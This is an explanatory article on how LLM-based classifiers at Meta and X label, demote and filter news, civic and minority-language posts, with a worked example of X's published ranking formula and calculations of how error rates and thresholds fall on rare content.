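# LLM Classifiers as Gatekeepers of News, Civic and Minority-Language Speech

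## What an LLM classifier does between posting and reading

An LLM classifier is a program that sorts social media posts into categories with the help of a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions. Some classifiers are LLMs themselves, while others are smaller, cheaper models trained on labels from an LLM. Platforms use them for content moderation, the enforcement of rules about what people may post, so most of the categories are problems such as threats, hate speech, fraud and nudity. The classifier outputs a risk label, a category or score meaning that a post may break a rule or be unsuitable for recommendation.

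Moderation once meant leaving a post up or taking it down. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a primer for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes the options in between, such as showing a post to fewer people, and notes that the EU's Digital Services Act counts these as moderation too. Software has made the first pass for years, since no company could hire enough people to read everything. People then reviewed much of what the software flagged, but LLMs are now taking over a large part of that review.

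Few platforms train an LLM from scratch to classify posts. Companies without their own model typically adapt another developer's general-purpose model (the base model), either by training it further on moderation examples (fine-tuning) or by giving it written instructions. In April 2025, Wisniak found that most of this work still came from the big developers: OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

### One post, from upload to feed

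Suppose someone angry about a ballot recount leaves the county clerk a voicemail threatening to burn down the clerk's house. A reporter at a small-town newspaper covers the threat and posts the story to the paper's page on a large platform, putting the quotation at the top, as reporters do.

Before any reader sees the post, the platform runs it through its classifiers. A classifier takes in the text, and often the picture and link, and returns a score for each category, usually between 0 and 1. The post might score 0.83 for "violent threat". If the system is well calibrated, that score is a probability, so about 83 in 100 posts that score 0.83 break the rule. In a badly calibrated system, the score only ranks posts from less to more suspicious.

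Someone at the company has to pick a threshold, the score above which the platform acts, and any threshold will produce some mistakes. If the rules forbid threats but allow news reports about them, acting on the clerk story is a false positive, an acceptable post labelled as a violation. If the caller posts the same threat in coded language and it scores 0.30, the platform misses it, which is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

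When violations are rare, even a good classifier can flag more acceptable posts than violating ones. Suppose that 1,000 of a million posts contain real threats and the classifier catches 900 of them. If it also flags one in every thousand acceptable posts, it flags 999 of the remaining 999,000. More than half of the 1,899 flagged posts are then acceptable. The share of flagged posts that break a rule is the classifier's precision, here about 47%. Meta's *Precision* (2025) uses the same definition for everything the company acts on, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the figure at around 91% on Facebook for the first half of 2026. A company can truthfully report that it wrongly removes only a tiny fraction of all posts even when a noticeable part of what it removes was acceptable.

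To estimate precision, Meta draws a sample of the posts it has acted on and has people label each one again under its policies, with a third person to break ties. This works well for catching noise, such as a classifier that misreads the word "burn" in a recipe. It works less well for what might be called value-laden misclassification, an error that comes from a contestable judgment built into the label. For example, the story about the clerk might come from a resident who runs a neighbourhood page, while both the classifier and the people checking it take "news report" to mean a report from a recognised outlet. The checkers will then agree with the classifier, and the metric will count the decision as correct even though the resident disagrees.

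What happens next depends on how the platform has connected the label to its other systems. For example, a platform might remove any post scoring above 0.95, send posts between 0.80 and 0.95 to review, and demote those between 0.60 and 0.80.

Removal is the simplest outcome. The post disappears, and the reporter normally gets a notice and a chance to appeal.

Demotion means showing a post less often or to fewer people without removing it. The recommender system, the software that selects and orders what each person sees, does this. The clerk story would stay on the newspaper's page, and anyone with the link could open it, but the recommender would push it down in followers' feeds or stop showing it to people who don't follow the paper. To the reporter, a demoted story looks the same as one that nobody found interesting. Outsiders can seldom inspect this step, though X has published code for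 its own pipeline.

With a score of 0.83, the clerk story goes instead to the review queue, the ordered list of posts waiting for a further decision by a person or another model. The order matters a good deal for news, because a story about tomorrow's recount loses most of its value if a reviewer clears it after the recount. It also matters whether the platform leaves the post alone, holds it back or demotes it until a decision comes.

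An LLM could also help the reporter while a post is in the review queue. Meta disclosed in February 2024 that it was using LLMs to remove posts from review queues when it was highly confident that they broke no rule. Wisniak cites a pilot by Google researchers who used LLMs in a real queue and reported a 41.5% improvement in the use of their human raters' capacity. A second model could clear a news story in seconds if it recognises a quotation in it, but could confirm the first mistake just as fast if it doesn't.

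In the evening, a reader who follows the newspaper opens the app. If the post has cleared review, it competes for a place in the feed with other posts the reader might like. If it hasn't, something else fills the slot, and the reader can't tell that the post is missing.

### Ratings, harm lists and written rules

Perspective API is the best-known classifier of the older type. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built it to find "toxic" comments and, according to OODA Loop, released it in 2017 for anyone to use. That June, The New York Times said the tool would let it open comments on most of its articles by the end of the year. By February 2021, the API was processing 500 million requests a day (Jigsaw, 2021).

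Perspective learned from people's ratings to predict how a reader would react to a new comment. The raters read large numbers of comments and marked those they found rude, disrespectful or likely to drive others out of a discussion. The model therefore has no written rule that a moderator could edit. A quoted threat contains the same violent words as a threat, so the clerk story would probably score high. Fixing that would mean collecting more quoted threats, having people rate them and retraining the model.

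Wisniak points out that most machine-learning moderation models learn from the decisions of people applying a policy rather than from the policy itself, so every inconsistency among those people passes into the models.

Guard models, a later design, are LLMs that a developer has fine-tuned to judge text against a list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are two that anyone can download. The model takes the text and the list as input and outputs a verdict, which for Llama Guard is either "safe" or "unsafe" with the category of harm. An engineer can use the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe" as a score. Developers made these models mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, where, unlike in news copy, a violent sentence is usually a request or an answer to one. A platform can edit the list of harms, but fine-tuning has already shaped how the model identifies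 each harm.

The most flexible arrangement is a policy prompt, a moderation rule written in ordinary language and given to an LLM as an instruction. For the clerk story, it might read, "Label any post that threatens violence, but do not label news reports that quote a threat to inform the public." If too many news stories are still labeled, someone can rewrite the rule that afternoon. OpenAI, quoted by Wisniak, said that using GPT-4 this way shortened the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. An LLM can also provide a written explanation with each label, which toxicity scores never included, but the explanation may not match what actually produced the label.

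The main argument for LLM classifiers is a strong one. Satire, quotation and reporting all depend on context, and a system that can take in a written exception has at least a chance of judging them correctly. Wisniak was sceptical in 2025, when the accuracy claims came from the companies and performance still dropped sharply on posts where context was critical and in low-resource languages, which have little training text or labelled data. Wisniak also thought LLMs were too expensive to run throughout a recommender system. Models have become much better and cheaper since, so that judgment about cost doesn't tell us what platforms can afford now. We need newer tests to establish how well the models handle context.

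Labeling posts with a policy prompt still requires judgment, however. Some of that judgment is written into the prompt, where a lawyer or a journalist could read it and dispute the wording, but the rest is left to the base model. The sample rule above depends on the words "news reports" and "in order to inform the public", and no prompt can define every such term. The model interprets undefined terms based on its training, so two base models given the same prompt might well interpret them differently.

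### The editor at the gate

Journalism researchers have long called whoever controls a passage like this a gatekeeper, a term that came from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. In 1950 David Manning White published a study of a wire editor at a newspaper in the American Midwest, whom he called "Mr. Gates". News agencies sent the paper far more copy than it could print, and Mr. Gates chose what went in. For one week he kept everything he rejected and wrote down why. He used about a tenth of the material that week. Many of his reasons concerned space or a better version of the same story. Others were opinions, such as that an item was propaganda or dull, or that he didn't care for that kind of thing. White concluded that the selection was highly subjective and depended on the editor's own experience and attitudes.

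Gatekeeping here means selecting what reaches the public from a much larger supply. On a platform, the recommender selects posts likely to interest readers, while the classifier only flags posts that seem risky. If the recommender uses those flags, the classifier in effect helps determine which news the platform carries.

Mr. Gates had his prejudices, but he was still accountable. His colleagues knew who had made the choice, and he could give a reason for it. A person with a grievance could go to the news desk, the publisher or a rival paper, and might get a correction printed. This accountability was limited, though. Mr. Gates wrote out his reasons because a researcher had asked him to, and his readers never learned what was in the nine-tenths of the wire copy he rejected.

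It is harder to say who decided about the clerk story. One company trained the base model, a policy team wrote the rule, an engineer set the threshold, and contract reviewers may have made the past decisions that the model learned from. The reporter can name none of them. But the reporter could not have named the contract reviewer who did the job before, either, and probably got only a form letter as an explanation. If an LLM can explain that a post came down because it quoted a threat without enough context, that is better than a form letter. Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to learn of a decision, dispute it and have it changed. An LLM could in principle offer more of it than an overworked human reviewer.

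The Oversight Board is the body Meta created to review its moderation decisions. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcome the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations, but object to LLMs "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms" without human rights necessarily at the core of the decision. They want independent and transparent oversight whether people or machines do the moderating. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in April 2020 that automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. Its July 2026 follow-up, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), no longer treats automated moderation as temporary, as the title indicates.

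### The change under way in 2026

The best-known public classifier is shutting down while the largest social media company is handing its review work to LLMs.

Jigsaw's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, goes offline after 31 December 2026. The notice on its site cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and offers users no help in migrating to another one. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) describes a de facto standard for measuring toxicity that relied on one company's definition of a contested concept and whose underlying model changed without warning. Outsiders could still look for Perspective's faults, because anyone could send it a sentence and see the score. A reporter can't test a headline on Facebook's classifier in this way.

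On 19 March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). The announcement did not use the term LLM, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the tools Meta had begun testing ran on large language models. The vendors are companies such as Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* puts the contract workforce in the thousands and describes its work as reviewing, among other things, what AI systems and users have flagged (the review queue).

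Meta promised that its new systems would work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with earlier coverage of around 80 languages, and would make fewer mistakes of over-enforcement. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta also promised to compare each system with its most experienced reviewers and to switch over only once the system had consistently beaten existing methods. The early successes Meta described involved scams, fake celebrity accounts, sexual solicitation, a hijacked account and a counterfeit sporting goods shop. These are real harms, but people rarely disagree about the right answer in such cases, so the examples reveal little about how the same systems treat a quoted threat.

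People would continue to make the decisions that Meta considers most serious, including reports to the police and final rulings on appeals against disabled accounts. Users could still appeal when Meta acted on a post, but Meta did not specify whether a person would hear those appeals.

Three months later, the Financial Times reported that LLMs had taken over about half of the requests that would otherwise have gone to Meta's human reviewers, according to heise's summary, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The reported half is a share of the review queue, not of all moderation, because older automated systems were already dealing with many posts before any person looked.

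Other accounts of the same report differ in the details. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the 50% to 2025. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account that attributes the figures to four people familiar with the matter, dates it to 2026. The later date fits better with a March announcement that still described early tests. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) applies the target to the whole review staff. The other accounts limit it to some content types, and none lists news or political posts as included or excluded.

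The people who spoke to the Financial Times thought the main motive was to save money, in the billions of dollars a year. Meta denied this and pointed to quality, including internal tests in which LLMs made 13% fewer errors than people. Some employees were unconvinced. One told the newspaper that the models were still removing harmless posts or "shadow-banning" them (hiding them without telling the author), and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Meta rejected the criticism.

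The same report said that Meta had been running its moderation on Gemini, Google's model, and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The switch could change whose judgment a label carries, even though Meta had said in March that its shift to AI would not change its Community Standards, the written rules. The effect may be small, since Meta also trains these systems on its human reviewers' past decisions, which should make different base models label posts more alike. It would be easy to measure by running both models on the same posts and counting the disagreements, but only for someone with access to both systems.

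The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, published on 1 October 2026, announced a study that will draw on the Board's early, confidential use of Meta's new system. The Board asked the public for evidence on how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how well the models handle low-resource languages. The Board has reviewed Meta's decisions for six years and evidently regards these as open questions.

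### Five claims

The worry that LLM classifiers have become unaccountable gatekeepers combines several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. For each claim, the fair comparison is with the human reviewers and older classifiers that LLMs replace, which also made many mistakes.

1. The base model's values enter the label. If this is right, different models given the same policy prompt should disagree about posts like the clerk story in a consistent direction. Random disagreement would only show that the models are noisy.

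2. The label changes reach. A model can hold any number of peculiar views about news without consequence if no ranking or removal system uses its output.

3. Errors fall unevenly. A low average error rate is compatible with a high one for crime reporters, for election officials, or for people writing in a minority language or dialect. It is also possible that LLMs have narrowed gaps that older classifiers left wide.

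4. Readers are affected. When one report drops out of a feed, another outlet's version may take its place and the reader may be none the worse. The claim needs evidence about what people see, and then about what they know, feel or do as a result.

5. Appeals do not repair the damage. The reporter can only appeal a decision that the platform has disclosed, and a story restored after the recount is over has lost most of its readers. If appeals turn out to be quick and to catch the errors that matter, much of the case against these systems falls away, even if the other four claims are true.

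## Published code and company papers: how a label changes a post's reach

Outsiders can check part of the claim that labels change reach, because X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that uses a post's labels to rank it in the feed or exclude it. The LLM reviewers at Meta and in Google's pilot work on the review queue, so they affect reach mainly through how soon they clear a post.

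X released the code behind For You, its feed of recommended posts, in stages during 2026. The 20 January version had about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines, according to Paul's *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*. On 15 May X added Grox, the service that runs classifiers over posts. The biggest release, on 13 August, included the weights of the ranking formula and the rules for filtering labelled posts. X said it was roughly 10 to 15 times the size of the previous release, according to Global Dating Insights' *X Opens More of Its Ranking Algorithm Code to The Public*.

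Twitter had published a ranking formula once before, in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that platforms often change the weights in such formulas, and that Twitter had already updated the file once. The numbers in X's formula have also changed since August, so every figure here needs a date.

Most of what the public knows about the August release comes from people who worked through the files and published their findings. Their accounts agree on the main numbers. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article for a Russian security news site, and *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by the marketing agency Foreground Digital, give identical weights for every reaction in the example below. Social Media Today gives the same negative weights, rounded.

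### Phoenix ranks and Grox labels

Grok is the family of LLMs from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The name is used for two separate parts of X's system, which are easy to confuse. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*, quoting VentureBeat, described the ranking algorithm as powered by the Grok language model. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide that comes with the code, gives a narrower description, in which the engineers adapted the transformer (the type of neural network behind most LLMs) from the open release of Grok-1 for recommendations.

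That adapted network is Phoenix, the ranking model. It takes a reader's history of likes, replies and shares, together with a candidate post, and estimates the probability of each action the reader might take, such as liking the post, replying to it or reporting it. Phoenix does not determine whether a post breaks a rule.

Grox does that job and several others. Its LLM classifiers give a post to a language model with a prompt and turn the answer into data that other parts of the system can use.

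If the story about the threatened county clerk does badly on X, either Phoenix or a Grox classifier could be responsible. Phoenix might predict that a reader will dismiss the story because similar readers tend to dismiss crime news, in which case the result reflects the audience's tastes. Or a Grox classifier might have classified the quoted threat as one made by the poster. Only the classifier's mistake would be evidence that a base model's values had affected the feed.

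### What Grox attaches to a post

Aras's *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* uses the May release to list the fields that Grox returns for a post. They include a description, tags, topic categories, a quality score, a score relating to minors and a score for "slop", slang for low-effort content. Topic categories are fairly neutral, but a quality score is closer to what Mr. Gates did when he marked a wire story as dull. Aras could not establish how the live system uses each field, so a low quality score may or may not reduce a post's reach.

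Replies get their own score, from 0 to 3, based partly on the surrounding conversation. The fullest account of how X handles replies is Clayton Bax's *Demoted, but not labelled* (Onyx Digital Intelligence), which traces the reply-spam code as it stood on 13 August.

One path looks for coordinated spam. Before calling any model, the software skips threads whose original poster has fewer than 1,000 followers, threads less than two levels deep, and replies from accounts that have a high internal reputation score or the grey checkmark X gives to governments and officials. A language model then reads what remains and picks out the posts that look like spam. Ordinary code discards the finding if the newest reply isn't among the flagged posts, if the original poster has already replied to the account that posted it, or if the model flagged only one post. Otherwise, the software sets the ranking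 score of the flagged replies to zero and normally adds a label called RiskyHighVizReply.

This design is more careful than letting a model decide alone. Once a reporter has answered a resident, this particular check no longer applies to that resident.

A second path scores replies in threads where at least one participant has more than 15,000 followers. A reply that scores zero should get the label, but Bax found that the software skips the label for high-reputation and grey-checkmark accounts and still writes the zero. If a county clerk uses an official account to correct a rumour under a senator's post, and the model scores the correction at zero, the reply ranks lower without a label. Only X knows how often this happens. X's tool for showing users their labels would probably have nothing to display in such a case, although Bax had not seen its output.

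The two paths also seem to use different base models. The code for coordinated spam refers to Google's Gemma family, while the reply scorer refers to a small Grok 4 model, with a Grok 4.1 model as a fallback. These references don't prove what runs on X's servers. But if they are accurate, models from two companies evaluate replies on X, and users can't tell which one evaluated a given reply.

The system stores each label with its post. Antipov lists labels for spam, malicious links, sexual content, graphic violence, abuse, incitement to hatred, violent speech, breaches of the civic-integrity rules, hacked accounts and impersonation. Another label, FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY, puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. X doesn't say that an LLM assigns all of these.

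A label can be temporary or apply only in some places. Onyx Digital Intelligence found fields for an expiry date, a list of countries and a list of particular viewers, and another that ties a label to an experiment. Some restrictions follow national law. For example, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the August code, describes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that keeps certain posts out of recommendations. In September, X began telling users when local law had reduced a post's visibility, according to Washenko (2026) in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*.

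### How a post gets its score

When a reader opens For You, the software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the reader follows. Phoenix, which also ranks posts, has a search stage that supplies posts by strangers similar to those the reader has engaged with. The software then drops duplicates, posts that are too old, and posts the reader has already seen or that contain words the reader has muted.

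Phoenix next predicts how the reader will react to each remaining post. xAI's guide listed 15 reactions in May, and readers of later versions count anywhere from 31 to about 60. The score is a weighted sum:

score = sum over all reactions of (weight × predicted probability of that reaction)

Suppose the reporter's post about the clerk is a candidate for a reader who doesn't follow the newspaper. This table uses X's weights from August and invented probabilities. The example leaves out other reactions, such as following the author or spending time on the post.

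| Predicted reaction | Weight | Assumed probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.0200 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.0100 |
| Reply | 5 | 2% | 0.1000 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.4% | 0.0800 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.0432 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.0047 |
| Sum | | | 0.1621 |

Because the reader doesn't follow the newspaper, the software multiplies the sum by 0.75, which leaves 0.1216. For a follower with the same predicted reactions, the score would stay at 0.1621.

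The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts. Soon after the release, people divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov reports that X added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct this. The average probability Phoenix predicts for a report is more than a thousand times lower than for a like, so without a huge weight it would have almost no effect on the score. Even with that weight, the report prediction lowers the score in the example by less than 3%.

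According to X's comments, a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person reporting, and the ranking system counts it only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. Mass reporting therefore doesn't subtract 234 points for each complaint. If a group opens a journalist's post from a link in a chat and reports it together, the reports should have little effect through the ranking formula. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that they could still influence moderation or the training of the models, which the formula doesn't cover.

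An unpopular news story can still lose reach without a label. If Phoenix predicts a one in 2,500 chance that a particular reader will report it, the report term becomes −0.0936 and the sum falls to 0.0732, less than half its earlier value. Some readers will report an accurate story because they hate its content, and Phoenix learns from those reports too. Outside researchers who find that political news gets little reach on X would have to separate this effect from that of a classifier.

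After the sum come several adjustments, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes them:

- If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the post goes into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a positive balance.
- One post from a small account that few people have seen may get a lift towards places 15 to 16 in the feed.
- A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75% and a fourth about 34%, down to a minimum of 25%.
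- Replies and reposts lose a quarter of their score even when the reader follows the account they come from.
- Another step spreads similar posts apart.

The rule about repeated authors could hurt a newspaper that posts each precinct's result within minutes on election night. By the fourth post, it would be losing about two-thirds of its score. Foreground Digital notes that the rule applies only among posts that are candidates at the same moment, so the newspaper can avoid it by spacing out its posts.

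The software then selects 50 posts, checks their labels and shows 35. Because the feed has a cut-off, a post's readership doesn't change in proportion to its score. If the lowest-scoring post in this reader's feed has a score of 0.05, the clerk story gets in with 0.1216. It would still get in if its score were halved, but a slightly larger reduction would remove it.

Advertising can change the order of posts again. By default, the software separates posts that advertisers consider safe from the rest, and it may move posts so that ads appear next to suitable ones. A story that quotes an arson threat would likely be grouped with the unsafe posts, though this step could only move it, not hide it.

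### When a label removes the replies

X now has a label that would directly affect this formula. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (Mick, 2026), a thread on a release from after 24 November, describes labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. A Grok spam check assigns them regardless of account size. X says of the reply label, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline."

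Local reporters often ask for replies. The clerk story might end with "Were you at the recount? Reply and tell us what you saw." Reporters have long called for witnesses this way, but the request has the same form as engagement bait. Whether the model can distinguish the two depends on a prompt that X hasn't published.

If the post gets the label, it loses the reply term of 0.1000, and the sum in the example drops 62%, from 0.1621 to 0.0621. The 0.75 factor then reduces it to 0.0466, so the story does not appear in the feed with a cut-off at 0.05. The loss is larger when the reader and the newspaper follow each other, so a local paper that follows its readers back has the most to lose. In that case X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts, which makes it 20. The same probabilities would give a sum of 0.4621, and the label would remove 87% of it.

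Nobody outside X can yet confirm that this is happening. X added the labels on 19 November with the feature switched off. In the later release, the software looks up the labels for the 200 highest-placed candidates, but the last switch, inside the ranking step, isn't in the public code. Mick thinks it is probably on, since the lookups would otherwise be wasted. That's a fair guess, though engineers also deploy features in stages and leave the last stage off while they test.

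Two other features in the same release are definitely off in the public version, but both would cause problems for news if turned on. One would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes or far more link clicks than usual, a signal X calls "negativity". Ordinary reporting might well trigger this penalty, because people repost flood warnings without liking them and click news links to read the article. The other feature would show only the best-scoring post when several accounts share the same image, as newspapers do when they run the same agency photograph.

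The weights keep changing. The "not interested" weight went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in the latest release, with three steps in between, while the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The new penalty is tougher in absolute terms, as Mick says, but measured in likes it has become slightly milder since August, falling from about 86 to about 79. Musk has also said that X is working on models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, which could help long reporting, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) judged the effect on feeds uncertain.

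### When a label keeps a post from strangers

Other labels override a post's score without changing it. After ranking, a system called visibility filtering checks each selected post and shows it, puts it behind a warning or drops it. The rules are stricter for posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that apply only to those posts.

Suppose the clerk story gets a label that triggers one of the 26. Its score for the reader in the example is still 0.1216, but the filter drops it from that reader's feed and from the feed of everyone else who doesn't follow the newspaper. Followers still get it, and their likes may keep the reporter from suspecting that fewer people are seeing the story.

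There is a good reason to treat strangers' posts more strictly. One of the labels comes from what X calls a "high recall" spam classifier, which X has tuned to miss as little spam as possible, even if that means flagging more harmless posts. Wrongly hiding a post matters more when the reader chose to follow the account than when the post came from a stranger and the reader never asked to see it.

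How much of its audience a labeled post loses depends on how many of its readers already follow the author. A newspaper whose post would have reached 8,000 followers and 2,000 strangers loses the strangers, a fifth of its audience. A resident whose post about the same recount would have reached 60 followers and 2,000 strangers loses 97%. The looser threshold therefore takes the largest share of readers from people with few followers, who in a local dispute may include the only witness.

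X's lift for small accounts does help such people. In August it covered authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. By late November, according to Mick, the limit was 50,000, and X was trying these posts only on people who read the post's language. That could help a post in Welsh or Basque, which would otherwise be tried on people who can't read it, but it also makes the trial depend on X identifying the language correctly. The lift can't help a post with one of the stricter labels, because the filter comes after the ranking.

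If the filter removes the post that started a conversation, replies that depend on it may disappear too, including those that correct or add to the original.

X's For You feed stops showing most posts after about 48 hours, although *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the exact limit depends on which source the feed drew the post from. If X withdraws a mistaken label on the third day, the correction will usually come too late to restore the post's reach in that feed.

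### The civic-integrity label

The harshest treatment X's documents describe, short of removing a post, applies to elections and other public votes. Twitter's *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach* set out a policy in 2023 of limiting the reach of posts as an alternative to deleting them. The policy's initials still appear in the code in a label named FOSNR_CIVIC_INTEGRITY, which Antipov found can limit a post to its author's own page.

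X's written policy, *Civic Integrity* (2025), describes the same effect in more detail. X removes the post from search, trends, recommended notifications, and both the For You feed and Following, the feed of accounts a person has chosen. It may also restrict likes, replies, reposts and several other functions. This goes well beyond the rules for strangers, because even followers would have to visit the author's profile to find the post.

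X's Civic Integrity Policy covers false information about how to vote, false claims that might keep people from voting, and intimidation. X rewrote the policy in November 2025. It now lists elections, censuses, major referendums and ballot initiatives, according to *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy* (Sifaoui, 2025).

Some accurate posts closely resemble ones these rules prohibit. "The polling place at the school has closed because of a burst pipe" can be useful news or, word for word, a lie designed to send voters home. A language model that has only the text can't tell which it is, and a model with web access may not find any report of the burst pipe for another hour. The policy also covers threats at voting locations. It applies to people who engage in or promote intimidation, which shouldn't include a reporter who quotes a threat, but it contains no written exception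 for news.

X reserves the label for "critical escalations", which reduces the worry considerably. The phrase suggests that the company reviews individual cases rather than letting a classifier label thousands of posts, though X doesn't say who or what decides. Ordinary user reports don't lead directly to the label. When someone reports a post under this heading, X asks for a Community Note, a comment that other users write and rate, which doesn't reduce the post's reach. A labeled post also carries a notice that both the author and viewers can see, and the author can appeal. An author whose post X confines to their profile is therefore better informed than one whose reply got a zero without notice.

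### What X left out

The most important omission is the prompts, which the Grox code loads from a folder that X didn't publish. A comment in the file explains that "prompts are excluded to reduce gameability of the system." Onyx Digital Intelligence found a small part of them in the published code, which assembles half of the coordinated-spam conversation itself. That half includes an instruction never to flag the post that started the thread, but the half that would define spam is missing.

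X's reason for withholding the prompts has some merit, because spammers would read them and write posts to get around them. People already use the published weights to gain an advantage. Mick's thread, for example, ends with a long list of what the algorithm promotes and demotes. But withholding the prompts also prevents journalists and lawyers from disputing their wording.

X also replaced several of the severity cutoffs with the placeholder 9.99, so a reader of the code can see that a label exists and what it does to a post, but not how suspicious a post has to be to get it. Some rule files are also missing.

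X released a small version of Phoenix, about three gigabytes in size, and the documentation says that the live model is larger and has more layers. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* rightly concludes that the code reveals the structure of the system, but the reasons a particular post ended up where it did lie in the trained model. The probabilities in the worked example are invented because nobody outside the company can obtain the real ones.

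Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is what X runs. On 15 July Musk promised to release the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to verify that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that some researchers, whom X didn't name, saw the ranking code before the August release, but reading code is a much weaker check than testing it against the live feed. Settings can also differ between groups of users in an experiment, so even a correct copy of the defaults may not describe what a given reader gets.

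Despite these gaps, the release is useful to critics. Bax could find the zero scores without labels because X had published the file, and X has invited outside programmers to propose changes. The company has also revised rules in public. One test in the code treated a back-and-forth between two people as possible reply spam, and X rewrote it within about a week to exclude such exchanges.

Code can't show how often the labels are wrong. Measuring an error rate requires a relabelled sample of real posts, like the one behind Meta's precision figure, and the data X supplied with the August code is synthetic. Bax argues that X must already have indicators of accuracy because the spam software counts its own detections, malformed answers and skipped labels, but those counts don't measure how many detections are wrong. If a classifier flags 5,000 posts as violent speech in a day, the counter reads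 5,000 whether 50 or 2,500 of them are news reports.

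## Formal models: rare errors, delay and shared classifiers

X and Meta publish little about how often their classifiers are wrong, but one can calculate the effect of a given error rate. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 1%, or 100,000, break a rule. Its classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It therefore flags 95,000 violations and 99,000 acceptable posts, roughly the same split as in the earlier example of a million posts. The classifier labels 98.96% of posts correctly, slightly less than the 99% that a program that never flagged anything would achieve.

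Now suppose 200,000 of the posts are in a minority language, with the same share of violations, and the classifier wrongly flags 3% of acceptable posts in that language instead of 1%.

| Illustration | Whole platform, 1% everywhere | Whole platform, 3% in the minority language | Minority language alone, at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable posts flagged | 99,000 | 102,960 | 5,940 |
| Precision | 49% | 48% | 24% |
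| Accuracy | 98.96% | 98.92% | 96.98% |

Three out of four posts now flagged in the minority language are acceptable. The platform's overall accuracy has fallen by 0.04 percentage points, which an engineer watching only that figure would probably mistake for noise.

Real violations can make up less than 1% of posts. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, the imaginary classifier's precision would drop to 22%. To reach 90% precision while still catching 95% of hateful posts, it could wrongly flag only about 3 in every 10,000 acceptable posts.

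None of the classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tried had both high precision and high recall (the share of violations caught) at any threshold. GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate but with very low precision. Many of the older classifiers' false positives were merely offensive, and some were tweets that quoted hate to discuss it, as the clerk story quotes a threat. The GPT-5.1 result is weaker evidence about today's systems because the model had no examples to learn from and gave only a yes or no, which left no threshold to adjust, and because stronger models have appeared since.

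### What a threshold implies about costs

Suppose a score is well calibrated, so that a post scoring *p* has probability *p* of breaking the rule. Call the harm of missing a violation M and the harm of acting wrongly on an acceptable post W. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p × M, and acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > W / (W + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. The platform in the earlier example removed posts above 0.95, which makes sense only if a wrongful removal is 19 times as bad as a missed violation. It demoted posts above 0.60, which implies a ratio of 1.5. An engineer who sets these thresholds is therefore deciding, perhaps without realizing it, how bad it is to silence a reporter compared with missing a threat. A clerk who has received an arson threat might well choose a different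 threshold from a reporter whose post was wrongly removed.

Using a single threshold also assumes that a score means the same thing in every language. Suppose that 80 of every 100 English posts scoring 0.8 break the rule, but only 50 of every 100 in a minority language do. With a threshold of 0.8, the platform treats a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a miss in English but only as bad as a miss in the minority language, even if nobody there chose this difference. To correct it, the platform has to find the score at which 80 of every 100 minority-language posts break the rule, which requires labelled posts that low-resource languages lack.

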